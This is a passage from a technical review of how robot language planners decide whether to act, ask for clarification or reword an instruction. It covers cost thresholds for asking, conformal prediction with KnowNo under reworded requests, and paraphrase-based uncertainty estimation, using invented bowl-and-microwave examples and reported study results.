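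In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) match each kind of uncertainty to a response. Their robot samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a vision-language model judge the outcomes against the instruction. The model first lists the instruction's possible meanings and their probabilities, then rates each outcome under each meaning. For "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model has to consider both left-handed and right-handed users. If several outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks the person what they meant. If no outcome is acceptable, it asks a person for a physical correction.

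In those experiments, the policy that produces the movements receives images but no instruction, so rewording cannot make it fail. A VLA policy can handle an instruction badly because of its wording, even when the goal is clear and the robot can reach it. Neither response suits this case, and the remedy is to reword the instruction.

A system can estimate task ambiguity only from the readings available to it. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer depends on whether the question refers to the 1967 or the 2016 film, but the question looks clear to a model with information about only one of them. They call the range of valid answers world ambiguity and the part that a given model can reach model ambiguity. Likewise, if a robot's object detector misses the metal bowl, the planner's prompt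 lists only the other bowl, and "the bowl" seems unambiguous. Tang and colleagues argue that a model's response should depend on the readings it can reach. That is reasonable for trivia, but when a robot misses the intended reading, its user still has to deal with the resulting mistake.

### What to do about each bowl request

A fifth wording, (e) "Put the plastic dish in the microwave", helps to separate the cases. In this example, nothing else on the counter could be called a plastic dish, and the policy handles "dish" badly, as π0 and π0.5 did when "dish" replaced "plate". The table compares each wording with (a), "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and adds the bare command for contrast.

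| Request | Task ambiguity | Chance of success on this string | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) harmless paraphrase: "Could you please place the plastic bowl…" | low, as for (a) | about the same | act |
| (e) paraphrase the system handles badly: "the plastic dish" | low, as for (a) | much lower | rewrite as (a), then act |
| (c) irrelevant reason: a sore back from gardening | low, as for (a) | the same, or lower if extra words distract the policy | act, dropping the remark first if necessary |
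| Bare command: "Put the bowl in the microwave" | high | high once the robot knows which bowl | ask which bowl |
| (d) the same command plus a reason that settles it: the metal bowl threw sparks | low, thanks to the remark | possibly lower than for (a) | rewrite as (a) if necessary, then act |

A rewrite can safely drop the remark in (c) but has to keep the information in (d). Without the second sentence of (d), the robot would again not know which bowl to take.

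Asking the person about (e) is wasted effort because they have nothing to add. If the robot asks which bowl they mean, they may well answer "the plastic dish", which doesn't help the policy. They might say "bowl" this time, or the robot might ask "Do you mean the plastic bowl?" and they say yes. But a system that can compose that question already has the wording it needs. Watts and Cui therefore rewrite the instruction before the robot starts, without consulting the user. If the robot fails under every wording, a person can still help by demonstrating the movement or taking over, but not by explaining the request again.

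### When a question is worth its cost

Whether to ask also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a failure carries a penalty of 20 and a question carries a penalty of 1, and asking prevents the failure. If the probability of failure is p, acting without asking has an expected penalty of 20p, so the robot should ask when p is above 1/20, or 5%. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule of asking only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the penalty for the question.

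The condition that asking prevents the failure matters a great deal. A clear answer removes the ambiguity u but leaves f, the chance of failing on the right reading. The expected saving is therefore

20 × [u + (1 − u) × f − f] = 20 × u × (1 − f),

and the robot should ask only if u × (1 − f) is above 5%. Take the bare command with u at 20% and a policy that never fails once it knows the bowl. The question saves 4 and costs 1. For "switch on the hot plate", u is zero and f is 98%, so acting costs 19.6 and asking first costs 20.6. The chance of failure is far above 5%, and asking is still the wrong response.

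With u at 20% and f at 80%, a question saves only 0.8, so it isn't worth asking unless a rewrite can lower f first. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) gives the same condition for language models, that a question is worthwhile when the intent is ambiguous and the model could respond correctly once the intent was clear. In a household-planning experiment, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026) chose questions by how much the answer should improve the result. Their method satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a policy fine-tuned to ask for clarification, while asking a fifth as many questions.

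To see the effects of false alarms and silent errors, imagine 100 requests. Eighty are wordy but clear. The other twenty are the bare command, and the robot has a 20% chance of picking the wrong bowl on each of those. It never fails for any other reason.

| Rule for asking | Questions | Expected failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Always ask | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ask when the wording is unusual | 80 | 4 | 160 |
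| Ask when the goal is unclear | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Asking whenever the wording is unusual is the worst of the four rules. It produces 80 needless questions and still misses all the ambiguous requests, because their wording is short and familiar. If taking the wrong bowl caused a fire with a penalty of 200, the four silent errors would add up to 800, compared with 100 for asking every time.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, derives separate thresholds for different kinds of mistake. The system decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, asking about a clear one costs 1, and asking about an unsafe one costs 2, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe, executing is cheaper than asking when

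20 × (1 − p) < p + 2 × (1 − p),

that is, when p is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the alternative is mere ambiguity, a wrong execution costs 5 and the threshold drops to 83%. On household instructions, the average cost per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler ways of deciding. But Derner scores decisions made on text, and executing a clear instruction always costs zero. Wording (e) would therefore count as a success even if the policy then went for the wrong object.

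People's answers are also imperfect. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies a simulated robot that has just failed and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. A wrong repair is penalized 10 units more than a correct one, and a question is penalized 3 units. With perfect answers, the robot should ask if its diagnosis has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. The study's scripted person was right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and misleading 5%, which raises the threshold to 41%. None of the six vision-language models tested adjusted properly to the penalty for asking. Three asked every time, even when a question was penalized as much as a wrong repair. Pathak and Krishna conclude that a robot should use measured accuracy and stated penalties to decide when to ask, instead of the model's own confidence.

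The model also has to interpret the person's reply, which is itself in natural language. When the scripted replies implied the cause in everyday words, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%, while two others stayed about the same. For the models that are sensitive to wording, asking a question may save much less than calculated, even when the calculation favors asking.

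## Conformal prediction and requests for help under reworded instructions

A planner's confidence can guide when it asks for help only if that confidence is linked to how often the planner is right. Conformal prediction makes this link by checking how much confidence the model gave to the correct answer in each of a set of labelled examples, then setting a cutoff low enough to keep the correct answer in most of them. If new cases are statistically exchangeable with the examples, the same cutoff keeps the correct answer in, say, 90% of new cases, even if the model's confidence scores are poor. That condition may not hold when developers calibrate a robot on terse commands and its user gives conversational ones.

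### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo, the kitchen planner that chooses among five lettered options, was the first to apply the method to language-based planning. Its developers choose an error level ε, and the procedure is then as follows:

1. They collect N scenarios and label the correct option in each.
2. For each scenario, software computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct letter. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little support.
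3. Software sorts the N scores and takes the k-th smallest as the cutoff q, where k is (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the correct option or stops the robot if none is correct.

This example uses nine invented calibration scores: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. With a 20% error level, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30. The table applies this cutoff to three requests for the plastic bowl. Its probabilities are also invented, and the other three options account for the remainder.

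| Request | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave." | 0.72 | 0.20 | plastic | acts correctly |
| "My back is sore from gardening all weekend, so would you mind putting the plastic bowl in the microwave for me?" | 0.55 | 0.35 | plastic, metal | asks |
| "Careful with the metal bowl, it was a present. Put the other one in the microwave." | 0.25 | 0.68 | metal | acts wrongly |

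The second request names the bowl, so the robot's question is unnecessary but otherwise harmless. In the third, the correct option has dropped below the cutoff and only a wrong one remains above it. The robot puts metal in the microwave without asking, because it acts whenever the set contains a single option, whether or not that option is correct.

### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee is that

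P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Adding the new case's score to the nine in the example gives ten scores. If the ten cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It is therefore among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and whenever it is, it is no larger than the cutoff.

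Conformal prediction's guarantee does not require a good model. Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. The share of correct plans was still 87%, against a target of 85%, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. If a model handles conversational requests badly, the robot asks extra questions when the calibration set contains such requests, but it can make extra mistakes when the set lacks them.

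Coverage leads to completed tasks only if the person answers accurately, the text description includes every relevant object, and the controller carries out the chosen step. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks were completed, because the controller succeeded about 86% of the time.

The probability in the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. For a particular set, the actual probability can be higher or lower. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a slightly stricter level, chosen so that a set of 400 examples meets the target with 99% probability.

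Plans with several steps need another adjustment because each action affects what the robot observes next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one case and assigns it the lowest confidence of any correct step. If the model gives the three correct steps confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the sequence's confidence is 0.4 and its score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The lowest confidence clears the cutoff exactly when all of them do, so a cutoff that covers 80% of sequences keeps the correct step at every point in at least 80% of plans. The robot can still apply the cutoff one step at a time.

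This protection requires the robot to ask for help often. When a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target of 75%, its plans were right in 76% of 50 trials, but it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The person's request also stays in the prompt at every step, so a wording that causes trouble at just one step can put the whole plan outside the prediction set.

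### When only the new requests are reworded

When people phrase instructions differently, the distribution of KnowNo's scenarios changes, and the proof fails at the ranking step. Suppose the nine calibration scores come from terse commands and the tenth score comes from a conversational request. The tenth score has a different distribution, so its ten possible ranks are not guaranteed to be equally likely. If the model always gave the correct option a confidence below 0.15 under the new wording, the tenth score would always rank last and coverage would be zero.

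Coverage can also rise, because a remark that settles an ambiguity, such as the one about the metal bowl throwing sparks, should increase the probability of the correct option and lower its nonconformity score.

A simple bound limits the damage. Let P be the distribution of the correct option's score for requests like those in the calibration set, and Q its distribution for reworded requests. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event A:

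d(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Fix one calibration set, which fixes the cutoff q. "The score is at most q" is one such event, so

P(score ≤ q) − Q(score ≤ q) ≤ d(P, Q).

Now average over all the calibration sets that could come from P. The first term averages at least 1 − ε, by the original guarantee, and the second becomes the coverage on reworded requests. Therefore

coverage on reworded requests ≥ 1 − ε − d(P, Q).

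Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive the bound in essentially this way. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version that also allows dependent data. Their bound can be up to twice as loose for independent cases, so the short derivation is better here.

The bound can be much tighter when the distance compares scores rather than requests. If the new wordings never occur in the calibration set, the distance between the two collections of requests is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee, but the distance between their scores can still be close to zero. The distance between scores can never exceed the distance between the data behind them, a standard result that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also uses. Barber and colleagues add that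 the distance between scores is often much smaller when the change affects features that the model ignores. If a planner ignored the mention of the sore back, it would give the plastic bowl the same probability with and without it, and coverage would not change.

The derivation uses only events of the form "the score is at most q", so it also holds for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which never exceeds total variation. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the total variation bound allows a loss of 2, which is meaningless for a probability, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version still supports a 90% guarantee. Estimating either distance for a robot requires a labeled sample of reworded requests, which developers could also use for calibration.

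### How 90% overall can hide 74%

Even with perfect exchangeability, the guarantee is an average over all users. Suppose 70% of requests are terse and 30% are conversational, in calibration and in use. If the prediction set contains the correct action for 97% of terse requests and 74% of conversational ones, overall coverage is

0.70 × 97% + 0.30 × 74% = 90.1%.

The robot meets a 90% coverage target overall, but its prediction set lacks the right action for about one in four conversational requests, compared with one in 33 terse ones. A developer who reports only overall coverage would not notice this difference.

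Average coverage also depends on the mix of instruction styles. In a household where 70% of requests are conversational, coverage drops to 0.30 × 97% + 0.70 × 74% = 80.9%, a loss of 9.2 points. The total variation distance between the two mixes is up to 0.4, so the bound allows a loss of 40 points. The bound is valid but far too loose here, because it covers the worst case, in which the robot is always right on one style and always wrong on the other.

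### Calibrating for each style

The most direct fix is to include conversational requests in the calibration set. This restores the overall guarantee as long as the set has the same proportion of conversational requests as the robot receives in use, but the split of 97% and 74% can remain.

Calibrating each style separately removes the difference in coverage between them. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that a separate cutoff for each group gives the target coverage within that group, by applying the same ranking argument to cases from that group alone. In the example, the cutoff for conversational requests would have to admit less probable options until coverage rose from 74% to 90%. The robot would then make fewer mistakes on these requests but ask more questions. For terse requests, coverage could fall from 97% to 90%, with fewer questions but more mistakes, so a developer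 might prefer to keep the existing cutoff for them.

Smaller groups make the cutoffs less reliable. According to the formula that Ren and colleagues use, coverage at a 10% error level varies between calibration sets of 400 examples with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If 30% of those examples are conversational, that group has 120 examples and a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Labelling more examples is feasible, since Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for 400 single-step examples and four hours for 400 multi-step ones. Collecting requests from people who talk like real users is probably harder. The team suggests that a robot could gather them in the home, with its user stating what they meant.

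Software also has to assign each new request to a group before anyone labels the correct action, and the guarantee applies to the groups that the software forms. If it identifies conversational requests by whether they contain "please", the group will include a curt order with the word and exclude a long story without it. A style that nobody anticipated has no cutoff of its own.

### Weighting the calibration examples

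When the calibration set contains few conversational requests, developers can give them more weight. In weighted conformal prediction, which Barber and colleagues credit to Tibshirani and others (2019), each calibration example counts in proportion to

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration.

The cutoff is then a weighted quantile of the scores. This restores coverage if the shift is a pure covariate shift and the weights are accurate.

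In the chattier household from earlier, each calibration example with wording (a) gets a weight of 0.40/0.95 = 0.42, and each one with wording (c) gets 0.60/0.05 = 12. The 20 conversational examples out of 400 therefore carry 60% of the total weight. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is only about 54.

If wording (c) never occurs in calibration, as in KnowNo's tabletop set, computing its weight would require dividing by zero, so the method can't be used. Free-form requests cause the same problem on a larger scale because hardly any sentence occurs twice. Developers would have to compute weights from broader features, such as style or length, and assume that requests with the same features are equally difficult for the planner. Weighting also can't correct for a concept shift.

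Barber and colleagues' own method uses weights that developers fix in advance, and it doesn't require them to know what kind of shift will occur. The loss of coverage is at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution changes when the new case trades places with calibration case i. Suppose a robot has 400 examples from its developers, each with distance d, and 50 from its own household with distance zero. With equal weights, the bound is 400d/451, or 0.89d. Reducing the weight of the developers' examples to 0.1 lowers it to 40d/91, or 0.44d. This suits a robot that stays in one home, though 50 household examples still have to come from somewhere.

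Correia and Louizos propose a method that needs no labels for the new requests. The correct option's score is unknown for an unlabelled request, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the options. These scores therefore bracket the unknown distribution of correct-option scores, and the method weights the old examples to minimize the resulting bound on lost coverage. KnowNo already computes a probability for each of the five letters, so it could use this method on a log of unlabelled household requests. But the bound applies to the average loss over all error levels, not the loss at the level the robot uses, and it can be loose. Correia and Louizos tested the method on images and a toy regression problem, not on reworded text.

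### Adjusting the cutoff during use

Another approach, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), adjusts the cutoff as new cases come in by comparing the coverage so far with the target, and it needs no description of the shift. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) object that extensions of conformal prediction like this one either require continual recalibration or additional estimators, or give only time-averaged or worst-case guarantees.

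A time-averaged guarantee could be unsatisfying for a household robot because it allows low coverage for some users. For example, coverage of 92% on 27 ordinary days and 72% on three days with a talkative guest averages exactly 90% over the month.

Incomplete feedback is another difficulty. When the robot asks for help, the reply reveals the correct option, so software can compute that option's score. But the robot gets a label for an action it takes on its own only if someone corrects it. A system that counted every uncorrected action as a success would miss some of the errors that matter most, so it would set the cutoff too high and ask for help too rarely.

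Users may also adapt to the robot, for example by shortening their requests because it keeps asking about the long ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study a similar problem with cars and pedestrians, where a new driving policy changes how people walk and thereby invalidates the data the policy was based on. None of the robot studies here measured whether users adapt in this way.

### Scoring several paraphrases together

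The remedies so far keep the score and change the cutoff. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the score so that it depends less on wording. Its evidence comes only from question answering and related text tasks, without robots.

Their procedure replaces the single question with a group of paraphrases:

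1. A language model writes six paraphrases of the question.
2. The model under test processes each paraphrase together with the answer options, and software records its last hidden state, the list of numbers in its final layer before it produces an answer.
3. A small separate network, the proxy, converts each hidden state into a probability for every option.
4. An option's score is the average, over the six paraphrases, of 1 minus its probability.
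5. Calibration then proceeds as usual.

Other versions of the score give closer paraphrases more weight or use the least favourable of the six. In the basic version, the user's sentence affects the score only through the paraphrases the language model generates from it.

This is what makes a guarantee under test-only rewording possible. Write T(· | x) for the distribution of paraphrases that the generator produces from x. The paper assumes distributional closedness:

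T(· | x′) = T(· | x) for almost every paraphrase x′ of x.

Closedness means that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same distribution of sentences as paraphrasing the original. Calibration uses six paraphrases of x, while a reworded test case uses six paraphrases of x′. If closedness holds, both groups have the same distribution, so their scores are exchangeable even though x and x′ are not.

The guarantee holds approximately when the two paraphrase distributions differ. If they differ by at most η in total variation, averaged over the paraphrases x′, then coverage changes by at most m × η, where m is the number of paraphrases. With six paraphrases, this bound is 12 percentage points for a mismatch of 2%. For a mismatch of 15% it is 90 points, so a 90% coverage target guarantees nothing.

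### Coverage and stability in the tests

The main experiments used seven multiple-choice benchmarks, each with 10,000 questions and six options per question. In the relevant setting, training and calibration used the original questions, and a language model reworded only the test questions. The target coverage was 90%.

One comparison method uses an ordinary threshold and scores each option by the negative logarithm of its probability, which ranks options in the same order as KnowNo's score. With the model Qwen3-8B, rewording the test questions changed this method's coverage by between +0.5 and −5.5 percentage points. The largest loss was on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, where coverage fell from 90.5% to 85.0%. With paraphrase-aware scoring, coverage on MedQA fell only from 91.7% to 90.8%.

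So ordinary thresholds often worked nearly as well after machine-written rewording, at least for short questions. The next table separates the effects of the method's parts, with results averaged over five benchmarks and three random seeds. Again, only the test questions were reworded.

| Score | Coverage, % | Average options kept | Set change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities, one wording | 91.4 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
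| Model's own probabilities, average of six paraphrases | 86.1 | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Proxy trained on original questions, one wording | 89.6 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Proxy trained with paraphrases, one wording | 90.0 | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Same proxy, average of six paraphrases (full method) | 89.8 | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Set change is the average number of options that enter or leave the prediction set when the question is reworded. The full method reduced it from 0.36 to 0.17, mostly because of the proxy. With the same proxy, averaging over six paraphrases reduced set change by a further 16%.

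Averaging the model's own probabilities without a proxy lowered coverage to 86.1% and raised set change to 0.58. Simply running KnowNo on several paraphrases and averaging the letters' probabilities may therefore make it less steady.

The average of 89.8% hides differences between benchmarks. In a separate analysis with three seeds, the full method's coverage ranged from 85.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 93.1% on a summarisation task. The paper also reports MMLU coverage of 92.1% in its main comparison and 87.1% in a single-run breakdown. The three-seed figure deserves the most weight, and it implies a loss of about four and a half points on MMLU.

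That analysis also confirms that the overall distance between score distributions is a poor guide to lost coverage. The largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.135, on a dialogue benchmark where coverage missed the target by 2.4 points. On MMLU the distance was only 0.059, but coverage missed by 4.5 points. Lost coverage depends on how many correct answers cross the cutoff, and on MMLU more of the shift happened at the cutoff.

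A robot asks for help when its prediction set contains several options, so the changes that matter most are from one option to several or the reverse. The paper doesn't report how often these happened. A set change of 0.17 implies that the set changed for at most 17% of questions, since every changed set gains or loses at least one option. That number doesn't show whether asking for help would have been worthwhile in those cases.

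The method also has practical drawbacks. When MMLU questions were processed one at a time, each took about 1.6 seconds with six paraphrases, compared with 0.02 seconds for the ordinary method. Most of that time was spent writing the paraphrases. The delay might be acceptable once per request for a slow household robot, but a multi-step planner could incur it at every step. The proxy needs labelled training questions, although a few hundred gave most of the benefit when nothing was reworded. It also needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep private. A version that used only the option probabilities had coverage between 87.8% and 94.0% when only the test questions were reworded, but its prediction sets were larger.

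### Do real requests satisfy closedness?

Xin and colleagues don't show that their test pipeline satisfies the assumption. They use one prompt to generate the reworded test questions and another to generate the six paraphrases for scoring, and they state that neither the exact theorem nor the approximate bound applies to this combination without further evidence.

Real requests are likely to fit less well. The program that reworded the test questions kept only the first sentence ending in a question mark, so it could not have produced a request like wording (d), which is a command followed by a statement about sparks. Longer inputs also seem harder to paraphrase faithfully. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with contexts of several sentences, the reworded questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 to the originals, compared with 0.84 on a reading test. Xin and colleagues attribute the difference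 to HellaSwag's longer, more varied texts.

A paraphraser that preserves meaning will probably keep the gardening in most paraphrases of wording (c) and has no reason to add it to paraphrases of (a). The two groups would hardly overlap, so the mismatch η would be close to 1 and the approximate guarantee would be vacuous. A paraphraser that reduced both requests to the same plain command would satisfy closedness exactly, but it would also have to recognise that the sparks in (d) must stay.

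A second condition, assumed in the paper's model, is that the reworded test question depends on the original question and not separately on the correct answer. But people's wording can depend on what they want, as when those who wanted the plastic bowl began to speak more carefully. Treating the wording as random variation would then discard information about the goal. This can't happen with true paraphrases, but collections of real requests will contain sentences that are only roughly equivalent.

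Still, closedness is sufficient for coverage but not necessary, because two groups of paraphrases can differ in every sentence yet produce the same scores. Developers could test whether coverage holds by collecting terse and conversational requests for the same scenes, labelling the correct action, and comparing how often that action's score passes the cutoff in each group. Xin and colleagues made this comparison for machine-reworded questions, but there is no equivalent result for people's requests to a robot planner.

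### A robot test that changed the scene

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) report that a conformal planner kept its coverage under distribution shift, including on hardware. To reduce how often the planner asks for help, they fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma3-1B, with an added penalty. The penalty applies when the prediction set contains both the correct action and another action, and it grows with the amount by which the probability of the most likely other action exceeds a cutoff δ. The model thus learns first to include the correct action and then to exclude the others.

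The model gave instructions to an agent in a simulated grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors. Before fine-tuning, it needed help at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the help rate to 12.7% of steps, and fine-tuning with the new penalty reduced it to 9.7%. Coverage was 98.7% in both cases, against a target of 95%.

For the out-of-distribution test, the team kept the old cutoff but switched from an 8 × 8 grid to a 3 × 5 grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. Over 80 scenarios, coverage was 98.1% and the help rate was 6.0%, compared with 95.1% and 11.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. A wheeled robot with an arm demonstrated some of the plans in a miniature town.

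The new scenes may have been easier. The share of plans that needed no help rose from 49.8% to 71.7%. A smaller grid may require fewer steps, which would explain the rise because each step is another chance for the correct action to fall below the cutoff. Coverage had also started almost four points above the target, so it could fall a little and still meet the target.

The team reports no change in how the instructions were phrased. The four types of task stayed the same, and "put the fire hydrant next to the red car" has the same form as the earlier "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The result is therefore evidence about new layouts and objects. A test of rewording would keep the same grid, objects and cutoff, and change only the command, to something like "That hydrant is in the way where it is, could it go over by the red car?"

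## Estimating uncertainty by asking the same thing in several ways

Paraphrase sampling estimates uncertainty without the labelled examples that conformal calibration needs, which must resemble the robot's future requests. Software rewords the person's request several times, the model answers each version, and the spread of the answers is the uncertainty estimate. Faithful paraphrases have the same right answer, so if the model's answers differ, it is responding to the wording. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, and the main robot test used vision-language-action (VLA) policies rather than an LLM planner.

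### Variation within a wording and between wordings

A language model can also give different answers to exactly the same words, because software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate this randomness from the effect of wording:

1. A language model writes m paraphrases of a question.
2. The model under test answers each paraphrase n times.
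3. Software converts each answer into an embedding.
4. Software measures how widely the embeddings are spread and splits the total into two parts.

The split is the law of total variance. With Y for the answer and θ for the wording,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]).

The first term on the right is the average variance among answers to the same wording. The second is the variance between the average answers to different wordings, which Cox and colleagues call paraphrase uncertainty. An embedding has many dimensions, so they sum the variance across dimensions. Their sensitivity ratio is the variance between wordings divided by the total variance.

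The table uses the two bowls as a small example, with invented probabilities. The plastic bowl counts as 1 and the metal bowl as 0, so if the planner picks plastic with probability p under a given wording, its choice has a variance of p(1 − p) for that wording.

| Situation | Plastic chosen under three wordings | Variance within | Variance between | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person asks for the plastic bowl, planner handles "plastic dish" badly | 90%, 90%, 30% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 38% |
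| Person asks only for "the bowl" | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0% |
| Person asks for the plastic bowl, object detector has swapped the labels | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

In the first two cases, the pooled answers are 70% plastic and 30% metal, so the total variance is the same. Only the way that variance splits shows that the robot should rewrite the request in the first case and probably ask a question in the second. In the third case, the planner picks the wrong bowl every time, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

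A low ratio doesn't prove that the task is ambiguous, because the planner's answers could also vary within every wording if it lacks knowledge that any person would have.

Real tests have only a few answers per wording, so the average for each wording differs by chance even if the wording has no effect. Cox and colleagues therefore compare the ratio with 1/n, where n is the number of answers per wording. With four answers, this is 25%. That baseline works for many paraphrases, but for three wordings with four answers each, the chance level is closer to (3 − 1)/(12 − 1), or 18%.

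### Results on trivia questions

Cox and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected 6 or 12 answers per question from each model and varied how many paraphrases of the question those answers were divided among. They scored uncertainty estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. AUROC measures only ranking, although they call it calibration, so a high score doesn't mean that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

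The table gives the AUROC of the total variance, in percent, for 12 answers per question.

| Model | Dataset | One wording, 12 answers | Six wordings, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 Base | TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
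| Llama 2 Base | Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Adding a paraphrase helped more than sampling another answer to the same wording. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one answer to each of six paraphrases scored 84.9%, better than 12 answers to a single wording.

Almost all of the benefit was in models further trained to behave as assistants. Llama 2 Base, which has only been pretrained, improved very little. Cox and colleagues conclude that this further training makes a model overfit to particular wordings, and they also cite the sensitivity ratio. On TriviaQA, with two paraphrases and six answers each, this ratio was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model, against their baseline of 16.7%.

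The ratios are weaker evidence than the AUROC gains. To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues add a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. A question that gets 12 identical answers therefore has a ratio of 50%. If the reported figures average over all questions, a model that often gives identical answers would look sensitive to wording just because of these constants. Assistant training tends to make models' answers more repetitive in this way.

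*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was a forerunner of paraphrase sampling. It gives the example of asking GPT-3 whether Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar. The model wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, and asking again in the same words would mostly have repeated the mistake. Of four paraphrases, two produced "Yes" and two produced "No". SPUQ's confidence is the share of answers to the paraphrases that match the original answer, so it fell to 50%.

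Across several models and datasets, SPUQ roughly halved the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The improvement levelled off at about five altered prompts. Not all of the improvement came from paraphrasing, because SPUQ could also raise the temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random. Cox and colleagues found that higher temperatures improved their uncertainty scores but reduced accuracy, whereas paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy.

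Semantic entropy, which they credit to Kuhn and others, addresses a different problem. "USA" and "The United States" are different strings but the same answer. The method groups answers by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. A planner that writes free-form steps needs some such grouping, while one that chooses a lettered option does not. Semantic entropy alone doesn't separate the effect of wording from other variation. For the pooled answers in the first two bowl situations, it is 0.61 both times.

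### When one wording is enough

One possible reason paraphrasing didn't help Llama 2 Base is that the spread of its answers to a single wording was already informative. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found this for base models in general. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and treated the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

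In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whether they replied in one word or a full sentence. Models trained as assistants were often overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics and made base models underconfident.

The proposed explanation is based on the training loss. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answers, but they are right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of those answers would reduce the loss, so pretraining should already have made this easy improvement. This requires that the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it writes the first word. That may not hold when it reasons first, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet written. The argument also doesn't cover training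 on human preferences, which has a different objective. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such easy improvements, but the rest of the explanation relies on partial proofs and the experiments.

Many robot planners use assistant models, often with reasoning, and the theory's conditions exclude both. The theory also requires the prompt to resemble the training data. If a VLA policy was fine-tuned on ten instructions, a paraphrase doesn't meet this requirement, so there is no theoretical reason to trust the spread of the policy's proposed movements as a measure of uncertainty.

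### Letting paraphrases vote on a movement

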